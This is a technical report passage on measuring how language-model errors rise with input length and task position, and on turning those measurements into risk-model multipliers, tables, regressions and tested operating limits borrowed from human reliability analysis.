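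In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run of 2 and 4 steps, 87% of runs of 8 steps and 13% of runs of 16. If the success rate per step were constant, 87% at 8 steps would imply 76% at 16. The scores in this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs per length, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 76% and 13%. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, so the rate wasn't constant, even though the geometric formula, which assumes it is, usually did better than the alternatives.

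The paper projects average success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100 steps, although the longest runs in the experiments had only 32 steps. It attributes these figures to an average success rate of 61% per step, but that rate would give only about 2% after 8 steps. The published figures may be averages over combinations with very different rates.

Mixing tasks in this way can distort a fitted curve. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half have a 20% chance. The average success rate is 51% after 10 steps and 41% after 20. A constant failure rate fitted at 10 steps would predict only 26% at 20. That prediction is too low because most of the hard tasks have already failed by step 10, so the tasks still running are mostly easy ones.

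The same problem affects curves of success against task duration. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need, so that doubling a task's duration would square the probability of success. Ord changed this view in 2026, after new fits suggested that the failure rate declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that success rates on tasks of different durations can't show such a decline, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Benchmark scores against context length have a similar weakness if the questions differ in difficulty.

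### Transfer to another model

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, tested directly whether a length formula carries over to other models. Their formula multiplies three terms:

score = [1 − e^(−A (C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − e^(−B (L/L₀)^β)] × limit term

C is the computing power used to train the model, and the limit term falls sharply once the input exceeds the context limit. The researchers fitted the other constants to 12 versions of Llama-2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters and context limits of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They lengthened the inputs by adding up to 511 worked examples, which usually help the model, so the formula describes how the benefit of extra examples levels off rather than context rot.

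The fitted curve extrapolated well to longer inputs. When it was fitted to inputs of up to 10,000 tokens, its average error on longer ones was 1.7 points in arithmetic, 6.7 in common-sense reasoning and 0.6 in translation. A curve that has already levelled off is easier to extend than one that may be about to drop, but the limit term also helped. Without that term, the average error in arithmetic on inputs beyond the limit was 10.4 points instead of 1.4.

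The researchers then applied the formula to five models they had not used to fit it. The table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored than predicted.

| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |

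Most predictions were within 7 points, across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. However, the researchers tested each model at only one length, its context limit. The results show that the formula can roughly predict a new model's score at that length, but not that it can predict how the score changes as the input grows. None of these studies fits a curve to one model's rising error and checks whether another model's error follows the same shape.

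Indirect evidence mostly suggests that curves fitted to one model transfer poorly to others. In the access-log task, phi-4's results required a different formula from those of the two Qwen models, and at 256 events Qwen2.5-14B was no better than guessing while gpt-oss-120b scored 95%. Yinuo Liu's fitted slopes also differed between models, and Liu explicitly declined to propose a universal law.

Long outputs show the same variation, and a model's result on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. Hou and colleagues found that on one task, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 50% at 55 letters and Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 21. When the task was adding numbers, Grok 4 reached that point at 73 digits and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 344. Rescaling each of the 19 curves by the length at which accuracy reached 50% made them look similar, but the drop was still more than twice as gradual in some as in others.

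Even closely related models can respond differently to length. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared models with seemingly small differences in design and training. At 32,000 tokens, their scores on HELMET, a benchmark for long inputs, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Training loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text during training, explained only 29% of the variation in these scores when measured before the models' extra training on long inputs, and 6% when measured afterwards. A curve fitted to one model is therefore weak evidence of how a closely related model will perform, as with the successive GPT versions in ATLAS.

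## How a risk model can represent these effects

Fitted curves transfer poorly between models, so a risk analyst might try the simpler method used in human reliability analysis. It needs only the error probabilities in good and bad conditions, and the ratio between them serves as a multiplier. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* has suitable data, because its experiment varied length, position and filler but kept the mathematics problems the same. The multipliers from these data differ widely between models and conditions, and many are based on only one or two errors.

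### From accuracy to multipliers

With 8,000 tokens of solved problems as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash got 4% of the test problems wrong when they came at the end and 16% wrong when they were in the middle. Moving the problems to the middle therefore multiplied its error probability by 4. The multiplier was 13 at 32,000 tokens (from 2% to 26%) and 23 at 64,000 (from 4% to 92%). The table gives the same calculation for all nine models.

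| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 7.0 | 17 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 4.0 | 13 | 23 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 5.0 | undefined | undefined |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Kimi k2.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

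Five of the 27 multipliers are undefined because the model made no errors with the problem at the end. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, for example, went from no errors in 50 trials to 16 at 64,000 tokens, a clear deterioration that has no multiplier. GLM-5.1's multiplier of 0.5 comes from a drop from two errors to one, which is too few to conclude that moving the problem to the middle halves the error rate.

Some multipliers stay fairly constant across context lengths. With unsolved problems as filler, Kimi k2.5's multipliers at the three lengths are 10, 12 and 10, and GLM-4.7-FlashX's are 3.6, 4.0 and 3.7. An analyst could use a single multiplier for each model with this filler, but it would not apply to the other model or to solved problems as filler.

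A multiplier can also fall because the model makes more errors in good conditions. At 64,000 tokens of unsolved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash's error rate is 2% at the end and 96% in the middle, a multiplier of 48. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, has error rates of 16% and 70%, a multiplier of 4.4. The newer model does better in the middle, but most of the fall in the multiplier comes from its higher error rate at the end. A risk model should therefore keep both error probabilities as well as their ratio.

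### Multiplying odds instead of probabilities

SPAR-H's correction for three or more adverse factors is:

adjusted error probability = p M ÷ (p (M − 1) + 1)

Here p is the nominal error probability and M is the product of the multipliers. Multiplying the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by M keeps the resulting probability below 1. For a nominal probability of 5% and a multiplier of 23, multiplying the probability directly gives 115%, while multiplying the odds gives a probability of 55%.

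The adjustment does little to reduce double counting when probabilities are small, although a summary of *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* presents it as a way to do so when factors share an influence. The formula has no input for which factors overlap. With a nominal probability of 0.1% and three factors that each double it, the formula gives 0.79% instead of 0.8%, even if all three factors describe the same problem.

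Using odds might still make the multipliers for language models more regular. The next table recalculates the multipliers as odds ratios for MiMo-v2-Flash among solved problems, with approximate 95% ranges calculated as if the trials were independent.

| Input length | Errors in 50 trials, end and middle | Probability multiplier | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2, 8 | 4 (0.9 to 18) | 4.6 (0.9 to 23) |
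| 32,000 tokens | 1, 13 | 13 (1.8 to 96) | 17 (2.2 to 138) |
| 64,000 tokens | 2, 46 | 23 (5.9 to 90) | 276 (48 to 1,580) |

The multipliers differ even more on the odds scale. A probability of 4% can grow at most 25-fold, so the probability multiplier of 23 is close to the maximum and understates how much worse the longest input is. A constant probability multiplier of about 10 would fit within all three ranges, but no single odds multiplier would.

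The two kinds of multiplier are also not interchangeable. An analyst who put the probability multiplier of 23 into the SPAR-H formula, with a nominal probability of 4%, would get an error probability of 49% instead of the measured 92%. Reproducing the measured rate requires the odds multiplier of 276.

### What fifty trials can establish

Two errors in 50 trials give an error rate of 4%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Dividing by an uncertain rate makes the multiplier uncertain too. DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unsolved problems was 24% in one sample and 10% in another. Dividing these rates by the 2% measured at the end gives multipliers of 12 and 5.

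The precision of a multiplier depends mainly on the number of errors observed, so testing a reliable model takes many more trials. Estimating a multiplier of 4 to within a factor of two takes about 10 errors in the good condition and 40 in the bad one. That means about 250 trials per condition if the error rate in the good condition is 4%, and about 10,000 if it is 0.1%.

A test without errors sets only an upper limit on the error rate. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit is:

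upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If a model makes no errors in 50 trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 6%. SPAR-H's nominal error probability for a simple action is 0.1%, about a sixtieth of that. Showing with the same confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without an error. At $10 per million input tokens, these trials would cost about $1,900 with inputs of 64,000 tokens and $30,000 with inputs of a million.

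Finding enough suitable questions may be harder than paying for the trials. The test needs thousands of different questions that resemble the real work and have known answers. Asking 50 questions 60 times each would also produce 3,000 trials, but it would mostly measure how much the model's answers vary on those 50 questions.

### Multiplying length, position and content

Even precise multipliers would give wrong predictions if the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the others. Suppose an analyst starts with MiMo-v2-Flash's error rate of 4% on a problem at the end of 8,000 tokens of neutral prose, then changes each condition separately. Lengthening the input to 64,000 tokens lowers the rate to 2%, a multiplier of 0.5. Moving the problem to the middle and replacing the prose with solved problems each leave the rate at 4%, so both multipliers are 1. The product of the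 three multipliers predicts an error rate of 2% when all three conditions change together, but the measured rate was 92%.

Factors measured in bad conditions can produce the opposite mistake. Among solved problems, moving the task to the middle of a 64,000-token input multiplies errors by 23, and lengthening the input from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens with the task in the middle multiplies them by 5.75. Applying both factors to the 4% error rate at the end of the short input gives an impossible 529%. The increase in errors occurs only when the input is long and the task is in the middle, and each factor already includes all of that increase, so multiplying the factors counts it twice.

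Human performance factors interact too, but usually less strongly. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report for the NRC by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes a review of more than 200 papers that measured factors separately and together. In most of the data, adding the separate effects predicted the joint effect well, while multiplying them tended to overestimate it. There were two main exceptions. Some factors matter only when another is severe, as when mental fatigue impairs complex tasks but has little effect on simple ones. Also, two demands on working memory that together exceed its capacity can cause far more errors than the sum of their separate effects.

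In one cited experiment, 120 students solved geometric analogies. Without time pressure, they got 1.2% of the simple problems and 8.3% of the complex ones wrong. Under time pressure, they got 4.6% and 37.5% wrong. Adding the separate effects of complexity and time pressure predicts an error rate of about 12% for complex problems under pressure, and multiplying them predicts about 32%, both below the observed 37.5%. MiMo-v2-Flash's results resemble exceptions like this one much more than the usual additive pattern.

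### The data behind human multipliers

The human multipliers are useful for comparison but have weak support. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, explain that the multipliers for especially good conditions come from expert judgement, with no direct link to data. They also warn that the factors may not actually multiply or act independently. According to Xing and colleagues, the uncertainty in older methods was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra report that the results of an international benchmark study of these methods and the Fukushima accident motivated the NRC to develop new ones. The NRC released its final database, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025 and has explored replacing SPAR-H with a method that uses it. Other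 industries still have little data. Yang, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Quantitative Assessment of Human Error Probabilities and PSF Multipliers for Railway*, asked 16 experts to estimate multipliers, including those for poor and very poor workload, because measured error rates were scarce.

The best human data come from much larger samples than most tests of language models. In records from German nuclear plants, which Xing and colleagues use, staff selected the wrong control 7 times in about 8,000 operations. But for a rarely performed task, the same records show only one error in 48 attempts without stress and two in 41 with it, which is as weak a basis for a multiplier as GLM-5.1's results. Across all of Xing and colleagues' sources, time pressure and stress multiplied errors by 1.2 to 2 in detecting signals and by 1.5 to 7 in understanding a situation or making decisions. In some practised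 physical tasks, time pressure slightly reduced errors. Human multipliers therefore also depend on the task, but they vary less than those for language models, which range from 0.3 to 48 across mathematics problems, partly because of small samples.

No one seems to have published an attempt to derive performance-shaping factors for language model errors. Existing work on AI and human reliability analysis mostly uses AI as a tool for studying people. For instance, *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to help analysts estimate human error probabilities. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) covers AI that detects human errors or monitors operators for fatigue and stress.

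### Tables of error probabilities

Instead of using multipliers, an analyst can record error probabilities in a table with a row for each model version and a column for each band of input lengths. For MiMo-v2-Flash, with the task in the middle of solved problems, the entries would be 16% for inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, 26% for 8,000 to 32,000, and 92% for 32,000 to 64,000. Each entry is the error rate at the longest length in its band, which is cautious only if errors rise with length. Among unsolved problems, the model's error rates were 78% at 8,000 tokens, 24% at 32,000 and 96% at 64,000, so the middle band should use 78%, the higher of the rates at its two ends. The error rate could still be higher at some length between them.

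The table also needs separate entries for different positions and types of surrounding text, unless the test inputs contain the same mix as the real ones. Suppose MiMo-v2-Flash receives 64,000-token inputs full of solved problems, with the task at the end in 90% of them and in the middle in the rest. Its overall error rate would be:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 92% = 12.8%

The unfavourable position occurs in only a tenth of inputs but causes nearly three quarters of the errors. The estimate therefore depends as much on records of how people use the system as on test results. If such inputs became twice as common, the error rate would rise to 21.6% even if the model stayed the same.

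Developers' publications rarely contain enough information to fill such a table. In May 2026, Chuyifei Zhang and colleagues checked the official reports on four major models for seven families of long-input benchmarks. None of these benchmarks appeared in the models' main results tables, although all four models' tables included tests of programming or agent work. The analyst will usually have to run new tests, and the results apply only to the settings used, such as the provider, temperature and output length limit.

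### Regression with interactions

A regression combines the results from all conditions in one formula. Suppose L is 0 for an input of 8,000 tokens and 1 for 64,000, P is 0 for a task at the end and 1 for one in the middle, and C is 0 for neutral prose and 1 for solved problems. A regression on the odds of an error, with every interaction, is then:

ln(odds of error) = b₀ + b₁L + b₂P + b₃C + b₄LP + b₅LC + b₆PC + b₇LPC

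With only the first four terms, the risk model would multiply separate factors for length, position and content. The other four terms let the effect of each condition depend on the others. For example, among solved problems, the effect of the middle position on MiMo-v2-Flash's odds of an error is about 60 times as large at 64,000 tokens as at 8,000.

Human reliability analysis has a precedent for this approach. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth identifies combinations of factors that raise the probability of human error beyond their separate effects. She proposes a model based on Bayes' theorem instead of simpler linear calculations.

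The drawback is that the formula needs a lot of data. It has eight coefficients for eight conditions, so it fits any eight error rates above zero exactly and leaves no data to test its predictions. MiMo-v2-Flash also made no errors in the middle of 64,000 tokens of neutral prose, so its estimated odds of error there are zero and some of the coefficients are infinite. Statistical methods can keep the coefficients finite by pulling them towards zero or towards those of similar models, but the estimates then depend partly on assuming that large effects are rare or that the models are similar.

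A regression is more useful when there are many tested lengths and hundreds of questions in each condition. The analyst can then leave out some conditions when fitting the regression and check how well it predicts them. Accurate predictions would support using the regression between the tested lengths but not beyond them, since the extrapolated curves for counting records failed badly.

### Operating limits and upper bounds

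A risk model can use a tested operating limit instead of a curve. The developer chooses a maximum input length and a fixed layout, such as always putting the question last, and tests the model under those conditions. The program that calls the model can count the tokens and reject inputs over the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate at one length is at most 1% requires 299 test questions with no errors, or 473 with one error. The developer should also test shorter inputs, because errors do not always rise with length.

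Some tasks require more text than the limit allows. Splitting or summarising the text keeps each input short, but a summary can omit an instruction, as in the email example. The test must therefore cover the whole procedure, including how the system divides, summarises and recombines the text.

An analyst can set a conservative upper bound by assigning the same high error probability to every input in a category, based on the worst tested condition. GLM-5.1 got 25 of 50 problems wrong when they were placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unsolved problems, so the analyst would assume an error rate of up to 65%. For MiMo-v2-Flash, with problems in the middle of solved ones, the bound is 98%, which amounts to assuming failure, as in SPAR-H when time is plainly inadequate. The bound covers only the tested conditions, and the error rate could be higher in an untested one.

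A high upper bound on the model's error rate is still useful if the rest of the system can tolerate errors at that rate. If a person checks every answer against the original document and reliably catches errors, a more precise estimate may be unnecessary. A second model that reads the same long input provides less protection because the same distractor may mislead both models, so multiplying their error rates could understate the combined risk.

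A risk model can combine these methods. The operating limit determines which inputs the system accepts, and a table gives the error probabilities for those inputs. The model counts any input outside the limit as a failure until someone tests it. A regression is worth adding only with enough results to show that it predicts better than the table.

### Retesting after an update

Each of these methods needs new measurements when the model changes. On the mathematics problems with 8,000 tokens of solved filler, MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost slightly fewer points in the middle than its predecessor, but its error multiplier was higher, at 5 compared with 4. Its multiplier was also higher on the ARC-Challenge science questions, at 6.5 compared with 4. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't justify reusing the old estimates or assuming that the update reduced the effects.

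The developer should run the same questions on both versions and compare the error rates in each condition rather than just their ratio, which can hide a change in the baseline. Even 20 trials would reveal a collapse, such as a rise in the error rate from 4% to 92%. Small increases take far more questions to detect, so the developer might run a short test after every change and a full one before relying on a new version for critical work.

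A change to the surrounding system also calls for a new test, because a different output limit, search engine or summarising method can alter the error rate even if the model stays the same. Human reliability analysts face a similar problem when the workplace changes. When the NRC needed error data from fully digital control rooms to update its newer method, it asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit earlier studies.
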